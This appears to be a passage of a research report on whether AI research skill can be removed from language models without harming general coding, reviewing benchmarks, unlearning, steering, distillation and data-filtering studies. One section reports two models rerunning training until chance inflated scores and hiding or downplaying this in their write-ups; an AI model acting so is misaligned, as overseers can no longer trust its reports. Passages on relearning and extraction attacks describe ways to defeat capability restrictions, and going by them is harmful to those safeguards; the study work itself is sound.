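An experiment by Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They gave an AI system the research questions behind two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One was how to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was how to detect faults in a type of neural network. The system had six days and $3,000 of computing credits for each. It handled the engineering well and ran hundreds of experiments, but it settled on hypotheses too early, didn't go back when a method failed, and left much of its time and computing unused. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a Chinese republication of a *Nature* news story, reported that the original authors scored the results 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6.

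That system ran on Opus 4.8, which scored a multiplier of 0.84 on TasteVal, not far below the best human experts. The two studies used the same model on different tasks. TasteVal gives the Researcher a clear score after each submission, whereas Kapoor's system had to judge the quality of its own research. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that benchmarks are limited to narrow tasks with easily checked answers. Two papers are a very small sample, and some researchers told *Nature* that tighter controls on the system would have fixed part of the problem.

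When Jaffe and Sherburn removed the score from four of their problems, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. Neither drop is statistically significant with only four problems, but both are in the direction Kapoor's result suggests.

A plausible reason for this divide is that reinforcement learning works best when a program can score each attempt. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and cautioned that the trend may not extend to other work.

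The divide doesn't help a developer who wants to restrict AI research, because AI research and ordinary work both include tasks on each side of it. The engineer with the stalled training run can check a fix by seeing whether the run speeds up, just as the shop owner can check that the order page loads, so much of the help a rival wants is on the same side as general coding. The judgement needed to choose a research direction is on the other side, but ordinary users also want that judgement for their own projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on everyday jobs at Epoch, including graphic design and planning research projects, and the leading models met only 65% of the requirements on average.

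### Epoch AI's attempt to reproduce a discovery

Epoch has also tested whether models can do AI research from start to finish. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which two models tried to match a recent human discovery that wasn't in their training data. The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to invent a post-training method that would beat a strong existing one.

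Neither Sol nor Fable 5 came close to matching SDPO's gain. Judged generously, Sol's method achieved 35% of it. But the method made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% when Epoch compared the methods at similar running times and excluded gains that came from breaking the rules. The full report (Owen, 2026) gives a corresponding figure of 2% for Fable 5, which Owen and Bye count as no improvement.

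Fable 5 and Sol both overstated what they had done. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning shows they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol's write-up left its reruns out. Both write-ups also presented borrowed methods as more original than they were.

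Newer models had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but they still didn't match the original score. GPT-6 Astra scored highest among them by partly rebuilding SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it, but stopped after several bad results. Epoch gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it fell short too. In this case, knowing the idea was not the main obstacle. This suggests that developers may not be able to remove research ability by deleting a few key ideas, although the evidence comes from a single discovery.

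### Did Anthropic's classifiers affect Fable 5's score?

Anthropic restricts Fable 5's help with frontier LLM development, so a low score on an AI research test might reflect the restriction rather than the model's ability. Inventing a post-training method for language models is at least close to the restricted work, although Anthropic's published examples don't include post-training.

Owen and Bye describe Fable 5 planning experiments, running them and writing up a method, so the screening clearly didn't block the whole task, though it could have interfered with parts of it. If a classifier had sent some requests to a weaker model, that model might have made the poor decisions. But the low score can be explained without a classifier. Owen and Bye attribute it to the model's own research, and Sol, which Anthropic's classifiers don't screen, also did badly. Still, the difference between 15%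 and 2% is weak evidence that Fable 5 is the worse researcher, since only Fable 5 was subject to Anthropic's restriction.

TasteVal provides a clearer case. Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1 refused one of the eight problems, and Jaffe and Sherburn treated the refusals as missing data rather than failures. When they scored every model on the other seven, Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.25 and Fable 5.1 had 1.68, almost the same as before. Scoring the refusals as zeros would have made a restriction look like a lack of ability. The refusals aren't necessarily about AI research, because the problems include defending models against adversarial prompts, which might trigger other safeguards.

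### What follows from scores that rise together or apart

Test scores that rise together across language models don't show that the skills are inseparable inside any one model. Older schoolchildren are usually better than younger ones at both spelling and swimming, because age improves both. Scores for a whole school would therefore have a strong common factor, even though a child who forgot how to swim would still be able to spell. More computing power and better training methods have much the same effect on language models as age has on children.

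Uneven scores don't prove that skills can be separated, either. Epoch's formula gives each model only one capability, yet it can reproduce OpenAI's uneven results exactly. With s set to 1, a 79% success rate at monitoring a training run puts the agents' capability 1.3 above the difficulty of that task, and a 25% success rate at writing serving code puts it 1.1 below the difficulty of that one. A single skill can therefore account for both rates if writing serving code is 2.4 units harder than monitoring.

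OpenAI's figures over time also fit this. Between March and October, success on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. On the same scale, these are gains of 1.0 and 1.3 units, roughly what a single improving skill would produce. But so few figures can't rule out the possibility that several skills improved together.

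A real model like C in the invented table, with strong coding but a disappointing research score, would be better evidence that the two skills can be separated. Even then, a developer might be unable to turn a model like D into one like C, or to stop a customer from training the missing skill back in. TasteVal has no obvious example of such a model among the leading ones, but the companies that make those models want both skills, so it may be that nobody has tried to build one.

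## Experiments that edit a trained model

A developer could try to turn a model like D into one like C by editing its weights after training. Nobody appears to have published an attempt to do this for AI research skill. All of the evidence here is therefore indirect, and comes from experiments that target other things, such as Python, Korean, multiplication, hazardous biology and particular copyrighted programs.

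The missing experiment would use a forget set of code for distributed training and other frontier work, and a retain set of code for websites, databases and everyday machine learning. After the edit, researchers would test the model on both kinds of code, then try hard to restore its ability to do frontier work. The existing stand-in experiments each cover only part of this procedure.

### How unlearning works

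Unlearning is ordinary training with a second loss added. At each step, the training program:

1. runs the model on some of the forget set and computes an unlearning loss, which is low when the model does badly on those examples
2. runs the model on some of the retain set and computes a retain loss, which is low when the model does well
3. adds them together, as L = L_unlearn + γ·L_retain
4. adjusts every weight slightly to lower L.

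The number γ sets how much weight the retain set gets. If it's too small, the edit also damages abilities the model should keep, and if it's too large, the model doesn't forget what it should. *Reasoning Model Unlearning* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2025) gives this weighted sum as the general form of the leading methods, which differ mainly in how they define the two losses.

*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) compares three definitions of the unlearning loss. Gradient difference uses the ordinary loss with a minus sign, so the model learns to give the right token less and less probability. Maximum entropy trains the model to spread its probability evenly over all tokens. Representation misdirection (RMU) pushes the numbers that one layer produces for forget examples toward a random vector.

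The minus sign is risky because the loss has no upper limit. Once the model gives the right token a probability of one in a thousand, it has more or less stopped producing that token, and the loss is 6.9. But training will keep changing the weights to push the probability down to one in a million, which doubles the loss to 13.8, and these changes can ruin the whole model.

### When the two losses conflict

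For each weight, a loss has a gradient, which is how fast the loss rises as that weight increases. Training moves the weight the opposite way. Trouble starts when the two losses want to move the same weight in different directions. Here is an invented model with three weights:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the unlearning loss | 3 | −4 | 1 |
| Gradient of the retain loss | 1 | 2 | 1 |

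Suppose the program takes a small step of size η to lower the unlearning loss. That loss falls by about (3² + 4² + 1²)η = 26η. The retain loss rises by −(3×1 − 4×2 + 1×1)η = 4η. All the harm comes from weight 2, where the gradients have opposite signs.

Most methods allow this harm and use the retain term to repair it. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, avoid it with Disruption Masking, which leaves a weight unchanged in the unlearning step if its two gradients have different signs. In the example, the unlearning loss now falls by only 10η, but the retain loss also falls, by 4η. They reason that pretraining has already brought the weights close to their best values, so repairing damage takes a lot of computing.

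The rule depends on the forget set and the retain set being different enough. If they were identical and the unlearning loss were the ordinary loss with a minus sign, every pair of gradients would have opposite signs and the mask would block every change. Sondej and colleagues found that the signs agreed for about half of the weights, which is what chance would produce for two unrelated subjects. For training-run code and web-shop code the share would presumably be lower, since both need the same syntax and logic. (It would also be a cheap thing to measure.)

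*Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) addresses the same conflict. It uses principal component analysis to find patterns inside the model that many training texts share, then removes them from the update so that the edit acts only on what is specific to the target. This should also work best when little of the target is shared, but much of what a model uses to write code for a training run is probably common to all programming.

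### Removing Python from small models

Sondej and colleagues tested Disruption Masking on Python. Of the tests that measure relearning, theirs is the closest to coding. They used three small models, with 14 million, 135 million and 1 billion weights. The forget set was Python functions from a public collection, with the comments and documentation removed so that the models wouldn't unlearn English as well. The retain set was text from Wikipedia.

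Besides the mask, their full method, MUDMAN, keeps a second copy of the model and trains it on Python, because training has difficulty finding and erasing an ability that the main model has stopped showing. It also rescales the unlearning gradients, which otherwise shrink until progress stalls. It edits only the first layer of each feed-forward block, where unlearning did the least damage to the model's performance on other text.

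Each method went through hundreds of trials with different settings. A trial counted only if the loss on Wikipedia stayed within a small margin of its starting value. Every trial ended with a fixed amount of relearning on Python, between 120 and 300 passes.

Almost every method tested made the models bad at Python, but relearning usually restored the ability immediately, so most of the methods had only suppressed it rather than removed it. MUDMAN resisted relearning better than the best earlier method, TAR, in every setup, by 40% according to the summary of results. The mask accounted for most of the improvement. In one comparison on the smallest model, the loss on Python after relearning was 8.5 with the rescaling and 4.8 without it. At a loss of 8.5, the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 1 in 5,000, so it was still useless at Python.

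That is good evidence that the model resists a short attack, but weaker evidence of removal, because a real attacker could train for longer. Sondej and colleagues also tried relearning through small add-on weights, but dropped that test because the results were erratic, probably because some random starting points happened to work better than others. An attacker could try twenty starting points and keep the one that worked best.

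A stricter test proposed for removed knowledge is to train the model on some of the missing facts and see whether others come back. Any that do must still have been in the weights.

For a developer that sells a coding model, though, the larger limitation is that the experiment checked retention on Wikipedia, so it tested only whether an edit can separate code from prose. A model that had lost Java, SQL and every other kind of programming along with Python could still have passed. The experiment doesn't show whether an edit can remove one kind of programming and leave the rest, and models this small could hardly have done AI research in the first place.

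### Other attempts to remove coding

*Reveal and Release* (2025) describes an edit that lowered a model's score on MBPP+, a test of short Python programs, to zero while preserving its ability to do school maths. The forget set was the model's own answers to programming problems. Preserving maths was fairly demanding because earlier work had found that coding and maths activate overlapping neurons. But this edit, too, was meant to remove all coding ability.

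Deleting neurons has worked less well. *Selective Pruning* ranks neurons by how much more they matter for the forget set than for the retain set and deletes the top ones. Li, Sun and Weng (2025), in *Effective Skill Unlearning through Intervention and Abstention*, found that Selective Pruning could remove maths skill and keep coding. When they tried to remove coding and keep maths, the model produced nonsense after losing just 0.01% of its neurons. They suspect the two skills share neurons.

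Even a successful deletion can be hard to interpret. *Dissecting Language Models* (2024), which introduced the pruning method, raises the possibility that pruning removes a model's ability to handle prompts formatted like coding problems while leaving its knowledge of programming intact. A relearning test could have helped settle this, but the cost of retraining ruled it out.

Li and colleagues had much better results with a method that deletes nothing. They ran Python problems through the model and recorded the typical range of each number in one of its layers. Together these ranges form a box in a space with thousands of dimensions. If a new request lands inside the box, the model stops and returns "Your query is not valid." They tried it on Llama-3-70B, with one box for Python and one for school maths:

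| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Python problems (MBPP) | 61.1% | 0.5% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 47.5% | 8.1% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 64.9% | 64.8% |

This apparent, nearly perfect separation is gating, since the weights are unchanged. The kinds of request it separated were also easy to tell apart. Li and colleagues acknowledge that keeping a skill that depends heavily on the forgotten one would need "a more fine-grained analysis", and general coding and AI research have that kind of dependence.

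### What relearning tests have found

To study suppression, researchers have built password-locked models, which perform badly at some task unless the prompt contains a secret password. Because the researchers know the ability is there, they can test whether methods for finding hidden abilities work. In experiments from 2024, training on a few good examples of the task was often enough to restore the ability without the password. This raises the question of whether abilities can be restored as easily in unlearned models.

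Lee and colleagues tested this with an idealised case. They trained one small model, with 100 million weights, on equal amounts of English and Korean, and another on English alone. The second model represents perfect removal of Korean. They then trained the first to copy the second's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two behaved almost identically. No unlearning method could do better if judged by the model's answers.

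When both models were then trained on Korean, the copy learned it much faster than the model that had never seen it. An arithmetic experiment, in which the models kept addition and subtraction but lost multiplication and division, had the same result. So even if a model behaves exactly as though it lacks a capability, the capability may not have been removed.

*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation for why relearning can undo unlearning. The numbers inside a model vary a lot in a few directions and only slightly in many others. Existing methods mostly change the few strong directions, which relearning restores most easily. A method that targets the weak directions resisted relearning better. This might make edits more durable, but it doesn't show whether two closely related skills use different directions.

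### Distilling the edited model into a fresh one

The same experiments suggested a remedy. Lee and colleagues distilled the English-only model by training a model with random weights on its outputs, and the new model was about as slow to learn Korean as the original. Distillation mostly doesn't transfer abilities that the original model has but that don't appear in its outputs.

A developer has no perfect teacher, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary unlearned models as teachers. The fresh copies relearned Korean, multiplication and division much more slowly than the teachers did. In some cases their relearning speed was close to that of a model trained on filtered data. Of all the results from edited models, this one comes closest to removal.

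Starting from random weights is expensive, so they also developed a version that damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)·θ_unlearned + αβN,

where N is random noise, β is its strength and α is how far to go. With α = 0 nothing changes, and with α = 1 and β = 1 the model starts again from scratch. More damage gave more resistance to relearning and took more computing to repair. At the strongest setting, the result resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, for 60–80% of the computing. On the imaginary 90-day run with 20,000 chips, the same ratio would mean 54 to 72 more days. However, companies often distil large models into cheaper ones anyway, and for those models most of the cost would already be in the budget.

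Results on a real pretrained model were weaker. Lee and colleagues tried to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. Distillation slowed relearning, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average, and other methods had a similar trade-off. They attribute the weaker results to too little training, since they distilled on only 0.015% as much text as the original pretraining used. Their explanation is plausible but untested at full scale.

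Distillation also can't separate skills that the teacher hasn't separated. In the arithmetic experiment, the teacher made with maximum entropy scored 80% on addition and subtraction and 1.3% on multiplication and division. The teacher made with RMU scored 62% and 6.8%, and distilling it helped less. These skills are closely related, so the maximum entropy result is mildly encouraging for separating AI research from general coding. But arithmetic is a very small part of mathematics, and an edit for AI research would have to separate skills across far more varied work.

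### Forgetting some code and keeping the rest

Some experiments try to make a model forget specific code while keeping its general coding ability. Jiang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Unlearning for Source Code*, chose 100 program files, made sure that CodeLlama-7B had memorised them, and then tried to make it forget them. Four existing methods achieved roughly 90% forgetting, but the model lost more than 60% of its general coding ability. Some edited models refused to write code, and others repeated line breaks or produced programs with broken syntax. Coding ability seems easy to damage because one wrong symbol can stop a program from running.

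The paper's own method, PROD, trains the model to predict plausible alternatives to the text it should forget. For example, if the next token in that text has a probability of 60% and two alternatives have 30% and 10%, PROD sets the first to zero and scales the others up to 75% and 25%. It then drops the unlikely tokens and trains the model toward the probabilities that remain. PROD kept more coding ability than the other methods at similar levels of forgetting, but the model lost more ability when the forgotten text was longer. This could be a problem for removing AI research, which would be a very long text.

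Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *UNBIND*, later compared fourteen methods with their own on two coding models. They first trained each model on 300 Python examples to forget and 8,280 to keep. These are some of the results for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B on one collection of code. Overlap measures how closely the model reproduces the forgotten code, and the last two columns count solved programming problems:

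| Model | Overlap | HumanEval+ (of 164) | MBPP+ (of 378) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before forgetting | 0.485 | 78 | 225 |
| Never trained on the 300 examples | 0.091 | 71 | 227 |
| Gradient difference | 0.004 | 0 | 0 |
| RMU | 0.481 | 76 | 221 |
| FLAT (learns a stock reply) | 0.076 | 43 | 200 |
| PROD | 0.230 | 64 | 212 |
| UNBIND | 0.004 | 76 | 219 |

Gradient difference left the model unusable, and RMU had almost no effect. PROD did worse here than in its inventors' own tests. UNBIND nearly eliminated the overlap, and the edited model solved only two fewer problems on one test and six fewer on the other.

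This shows that an edit can be precise within code, which the Python experiment couldn't show. But the edit targeted the text of particular programs. A model that can't recite a company's training loop may still be able to write a different one that would serve a customer building a language model just as well. To count as removing a skill, forgetting has to extend beyond the examples in the forget set. *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned* (2026), which deals with outdated programming commands, makes this one of its criteria for success.

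An experiment on cybersecurity comes closer to targeting a skill. Easley and Farquhar (2026), in *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, trained Gemma 2 9B to represent requests for offensive security knowledge internally as if they were ordinary requests. Its accuracy on questions about cyberattacks fell sharply, with negligible loss on questions about general computing, a closely related subject, as general coding is to AI research. The method changes how the model interprets a request, so it is safer to call the result suppression than removal. The questions were also multiple-choice, which mostly tests what a model knows, and that is only part of being able to do the work.

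### Adapters, steering vectors and their side effects

Targeted fine-tuning changes what a model does by training it further on examples of one behaviour, such as giving a stock reply to requests about training runs. The side effects of FLAT, one such method, varied widely. After FLAT, the Qwen model could no longer solve 35 of the 78 HumanEval+ problems it could solve before, but on another collection of code CodeLlama lost only one of 36.

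An adapter confines the training to a small set of extra weights. The common kind replaces a grid of weights W with W + BA, where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it has 16.8 million weights. With a shared dimension of 16, B and A together have about 131,000. The original weights don't change, so the adapter suppresses an ability without removing it, and a developer can switch the adapter on for one request and off for the next.

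UNBIND's small losses are measured after an earlier training step that had already caused a larger one. In that step, Shan and colleagues used adapters to teach their models the code they would later forget. The Qwen model solved 121 of the 164 HumanEval+ problems before the step and 78 after it, or 91 with the second collection. Training without the 300 examples to forget did similar damage (71 and 87), so the larger loss came from some routine training on ordinary Python rather than from those examples.

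As a model runs, each layer produces a list of numbers h for every token. Steering adds or subtracts a fixed list v, called a steering vector, chosen to make some behaviour more or less likely. UNBIND applies steering only to selected tokens. It uses one direction to compute a score a(h) for how strongly a token resembles the code to forget. It replaces h with h − κ·a(h)·v only if the score reaches a threshold, where κ sets the strength.

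Steering preserved coding ability only because a detector with a threshold decided when to apply v. When Shan and colleagues applied v to every token, the MBPP+ score fell to zero in three of their four setups, and from 163 to 37 in the fourth. To steer a model away from AI research, a developer would need a detector that recognises AI research, which is harder than recognising 300 known files. Anthropic briefly used steering and adapters in this way in the first version of its June restriction.

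Small losses are also hard to detect with the usual tests. *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) compares two ways of making a model forget fictional authors, a task unrelated to code. The model solved 41.5% of HumanEval problems with the new method and 45.1% with the old one. The difference is six problems out of 164, which is well within the noise, and it would have to reach about 18 to be statistically significant. A model can therefore show no significant harm on this test and still have lost ability that paying customers would notice, especially as the test problems are short functions and customers now give agents jobs that take a day.

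### Models that reason before they answer

Most of these experiments used models that answer straight away. A reasoning model first writes out its working, called a reasoning trace, so forgotten material can appear there as well as in the answer. *REDaCT* (2026) therefore defines success as keeping the material out of both, including anything a model could indirectly reconstruct.

Wang and colleagues measured the problem on two open reasoning models. They used RMU to remove hazardous knowledge, asked multiple-choice questions about it, and had another model judge whether each trace gave away anything useful. They also developed a version of RMU that applies the random-vector loss to the traces as well, with worked maths problems added to what the model has to retain. For the larger model, with 14 billion weights, the results were:

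| | Original | RMU | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous questions answered correctly | 75.7% | 30.6% | 30.7% |
| Traces that leaked something | 86.5% | 31.2% | 0.0% |
| Hard maths problems (MATH-500) | 93.8% | 72.9% | 91.0% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 73.4% | 68.2% | 68.4% |

After RMU, the answers were only slightly more accurate than guessing among four options, but almost a third of the reasoning traces still contained relevant knowledge, as did 19.7% in the smaller model. Ordinary RMU had suppressed the correct answers but left much of the knowledge behind them. A developer could hide the traces from customers who don't need to see the reasoning.

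The damage to maths matters more for a coding product, because planning a change to a large program takes the same kind of long reasoning. The new method repaired nearly all of that damage, but only because it included the worked problems. When Wang and colleagues left them out, the smaller model scored zero on all three reasoning tests.

Maths has little in common with hazardous biology, which helped because the model could be trained on one without also being trained on the other. A developer trying to protect coding would need worked examples of coding, many of which would exercise the skills the developer was trying to remove. Wang and colleagues also didn't test relearning, so even the new method may have suppressed the knowledge rather than removed it, despite the clean traces.

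### Claude Opus 4.7

Anthropic has reported trying something similar on a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. During training, the company "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber capabilities, as quoted by ITPro. Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, shortly after deciding to limit access to the more capable Mythos Preview because of that model's skill at finding security flaws.

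Coding doesn't seem to have suffered. The Decoder's headline, *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding*, is typical of the reception, and Anthropic's announcement, reproduced in *Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*, reported better results than Opus 4.6 on a range of benchmarks. Cyber ability was similar to Opus 4.6's, according to *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, thezvi's summary of the model card.

A developer would hope for this pattern, in which one skill stays flat while a closely related one improves. But nobody outside Anthropic can compare Opus 4.7 with the same model trained without the effort. In that version, cyber ability might have risen a lot or stayed flat anyway, and coding might have improved more. Any effect may also have been suppression rather than removal. Anthropic evidently didn't rely on the training alone, because it released the model with safeguards that detect and block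 prohibited or high-risk cybersecurity requests.

### When customers can't touch the weights

Relearning requires training the model, which someone using Claude or GPT through a website can't do. If an ability never appears for that user, it makes no practical difference whether it was removed or only suppressed. Suppression may therefore be enough for a developer that keeps its weights private, as long as determined prompting can't bring the ability back.

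Shan and colleagues made 30 attempts to extract each of the 300 programs the model was meant to forget, rewording the request and sometimes supplying the first lines. Before the edit, the attempts recovered an exact passage of at least 50 tokens from between 188 and 262 of the programs, depending on the setup, compared with no more than two afterwards. Customers can't switch the steering off, though an attacker with full access to the model could.

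The distinction still matters if the weights leak, or if the developer sells fine-tuning, which lets customers train a private copy of the model. It can matter even without an attacker, since Sondej and colleagues cite evidence that further training for an innocent purpose can bring suppressed knowledge back. Developers update their models often, and would need to repeat their tests each time.

Removal has a limit of its own, because a customer can paste the missing knowledge, such as a textbook chapter, into the prompt.

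## Experiments that change what a model learns

To make a model unlearn a skill, a developer has to locate it after it has spread through the model's weights. Filtering the training data avoids this problem because the model never learns the skill. To test directly whether filtering harms general coding, a developer would remove AI research from the training data and check whether the model can still do ordinary coding tasks, such as fixing a web shop's order page.

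Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tries to remove help with frontier AI research from a model without harming its general coding. Researchers have instead filtered out hazardous biology, medicine, Spanish, viral proteins and two programming languages, Lisp and Rust. The Rust experiment is the closest to the question here.

### How data filtering works

A typical filtering experiment has six steps:

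1. Choose what the model shouldn't learn, and collect examples of it.
2. Label the training text with a keyword list or a small classifier, since there is far too much for people to read.
3. Drop the labelled text or mask it.
4. Train one model from scratch on what remains, and another on everything for comparison.
5. Test both models on the forget set and the retain set.
6. Train the filtered model on the missing subject, and count how much text it needs to catch up.

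Masking leaves the text in place but stops the model from learning to predict it. The loss becomes

L = −(1/M) Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁),

where mₜ is 0 for a masked token and 1 for any other, and M is the number of unmasked tokens. The model can still read a masked token when it predicts the ones after it. A stricter version replaces masked tokens with a blank marker, so the model never sees them at all.

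### Filtering out hazardous biology

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026) trained several models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each. They wanted to keep out biology relevant to weapons, and used fairly harmless material as a stand-in for the dangerous kind. Their stricter filter dropped every document that contained two or more terms from a keyword list. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main training set and 9.36% in a smaller, higher-quality set used at the end of training. A gentler version used a classifier to recheck the flagged documents in the smaller set, and removed 4.96% of that set.

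Filters like these flag a lot of harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biology classifier has 44% precision at 98% recall, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

The filtered models did no better than chance on fill-in-the-blank questions about the hazardous material. Their multiple-choice scores also fell, though not as far as with Circuit Breaking, a technique that trains a finished model to scramble its internal numbers when the subject comes up. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, but none of those tests involves writing a program.

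The filtered models then withstood 10,000 steps of retraining on about 300 million tokens of text about the subject, over ten times as much as earlier methods could withstand. Retraining on unrelated Wikipedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, though it quickly undid Circuit Breaking. This is much better evidence of removal than there is for most edited models.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that an attacker with suitable text could undo the filter for less than $100 in chip time. O'Brien and colleagues expect the text to be the main obstacle, because the dataset they used, along with its test questions, cost over $200,000 to make.

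The filter failed completely when the prompt included the text a question was based on. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions, each based on the summary of a scientific paper, and asked them with and without the summary in the prompt. The filtered models answered well when they were given the summary. Adding Circuit Breaking prevented this, but no defence worked against retraining combined with a prompt that included the summary.

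This is a problem for a company like Anthropic because any customer can paste a paper into the prompt, even though none can download and retrain the weights.

### Filtering single tokens, and the damage next door

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) compared document filters with token filters by trying to remove a model's knowledge of medicine while keeping its knowledge of biology. If a web page about farming contains one sentence on food poisoning, a document filter must keep or drop the whole page, whereas a token filter can remove just that sentence. The paper's classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, because a word like "virus" may refer to medicine or to computer security.

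The models had between 61 million and 1.8 billion weights, and token filtering and document filtering both worked better as the models grew. At the largest size, the token-filtered model predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing. The document-filtered model did about as well as one trained with about 1/30. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored near chance.

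Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, found the same trend in models with up to 5 billion weights. They suggest that a small model mostly learns how language works, which any text can teach, while a large one also learns the subject itself, which other text can't teach. The result is encouraging, but commercial models are far larger. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if a very capable model can learn a subject from the few passages left in its training data.

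Biology suffered slightly from token filtering in their experiment, and subjects further from medicine didn't suffer at all. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, measured this damage more finely, using how surprised a model is by the right answer to a question. They also tried something more aggressive than filtering. Every 50 steps of ordinary training, their method takes one step that makes the model worse at some of the removed medical documents. These are their results for models with about 1 billion weights:

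| Method | Extra loss, medicine | Extra loss, biology | Extra loss, general knowledge | Retraining needed (million tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 1.27 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Token filtering | 3.04 | 1.01 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 4.69 | 1.13 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| DETER | 4.09 | 0.59 | 0.16 | 2.09 |

With DETER, the model needed 20 times as much retraining as with filtering alone to predict medical papers as well as an unfiltered model. That retraining takes only about 0.01% as much text as the original training, so it would delay a serious attacker very little.

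The biology column matters more to a developer selling a coding model. Depending on the method, the model lost between a seventh and a third as much biology as medicine, while its general knowledge hardly changed. If AI research is as closely related to general coding as medicine is to biology, removing it would also harm the coding ability the developer sells. Nobody has measured whether AI research and general coding are more or less closely related than medicine and biology.

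Maiwald and colleagues removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict protein sequences, and performance on other proteins barely changed. Apparently the models could learn about other proteins without the viral ones. However, retraining restored the largest model's performance on viral proteins for between $47 and $79. That model has 3 billion weights.

### Giving a subject its own weights

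Filtering depends on good labels, because anything the classifier misses goes into the model. Gradient routing is less sensitive to this. It lets the model learn the unwanted subject, but steers the learning into a few weights that the developer can delete. Shilov and colleagues developed a version called Selective Gradient Masking, which first sets aside a small group of weights in every layer. What happens next depends on the label:

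- For text labelled as unwanted, the program runs the whole model and calculates a gradient for every weight, then sets the gradients outside the reserved group to zero. Only the reserved weights change.
- For text labelled as safe, the program switches the reserved weights off, so that the rest of the model learns to work without them.
- For unlabelled text, training proceeds as usual and any weight can change.

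After training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

The method still works when some labels are missing because the reserved weights specialize. Once they handle most of the Spanish text, for example, an unlabelled Spanish sentence mainly changes those weights because they already produce the prediction. Shilov and colleagues checked this by measuring which weights each kind of text would change without masking.

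They tested the method on a model with 64 million weights that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. When they left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, 144 million tokens of it reached the model as ordinary text. After the deletion, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% had leaked. A model trained on filtered data would have learned from all 144 million. However, the method also made the model worse at English. In a run with 1% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model ended up about as good at English as a filtered model was 80% of the way through training.

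The biology experiment used a model with 254 million weights, trained on English Wikipedia with the encyclopedia's own topic labels. At any given level of general knowledge, the model knew less biology than one trained on filtered articles. On medicine, chemistry and earth science, it did better than a model trained without biology or those three subjects, and worse than one trained without biology alone. Recovering the biology took 350 steps of retraining, as many as with the stricter filter and seven times as many as with RMU. The method needed 5–6% more compute to reach the same general knowledge.

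Roland and colleagues gave each unwanted subject a separate removable module. The subjects were virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a rarely used programming language that stood in for a company's specialised code. One training run produced a model that could behave like any of five separately filtered models, depending on which modules were switched on. When half the training text had no label, the model without its modules performed about as well on the removed subjects as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtering.

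The Lisp module is a rare attempt to remove one kind of programming from a model while keeping the others. But at 60%, the model is still far from ignorant of Lisp, and the experiment measured how well it predicts text, not whether its programs work. Roland and colleagues also acknowledge that it may be impossible to separate an unwanted ability from a wanted one when the two overlap heavily.

### Filtering out a programming language

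In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained a model with 7 billion weights on text from which they had removed 97% of the documents about Rust, a language for fast, low-level software. They then tested it by asking for 212 small Rust functions. The filtered model's attempts compiled, meaning they were valid Rust, 18% of the time, compared with 45% for an unfiltered model.

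The filter made the model worse at Rust, but the model regained most of that ability with relatively little training. Marosi and Antal put the filtered documents back into the training data and continued training. Before this, the filtered model predicted Rust terms with 52% accuracy, compared with 76% for the unfiltered model. It closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the training that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy from scratch. After extra training equal to 13% of the original amount, 37% of its programs compiled, compared with 41% for the unfiltered model, which had also kept training.

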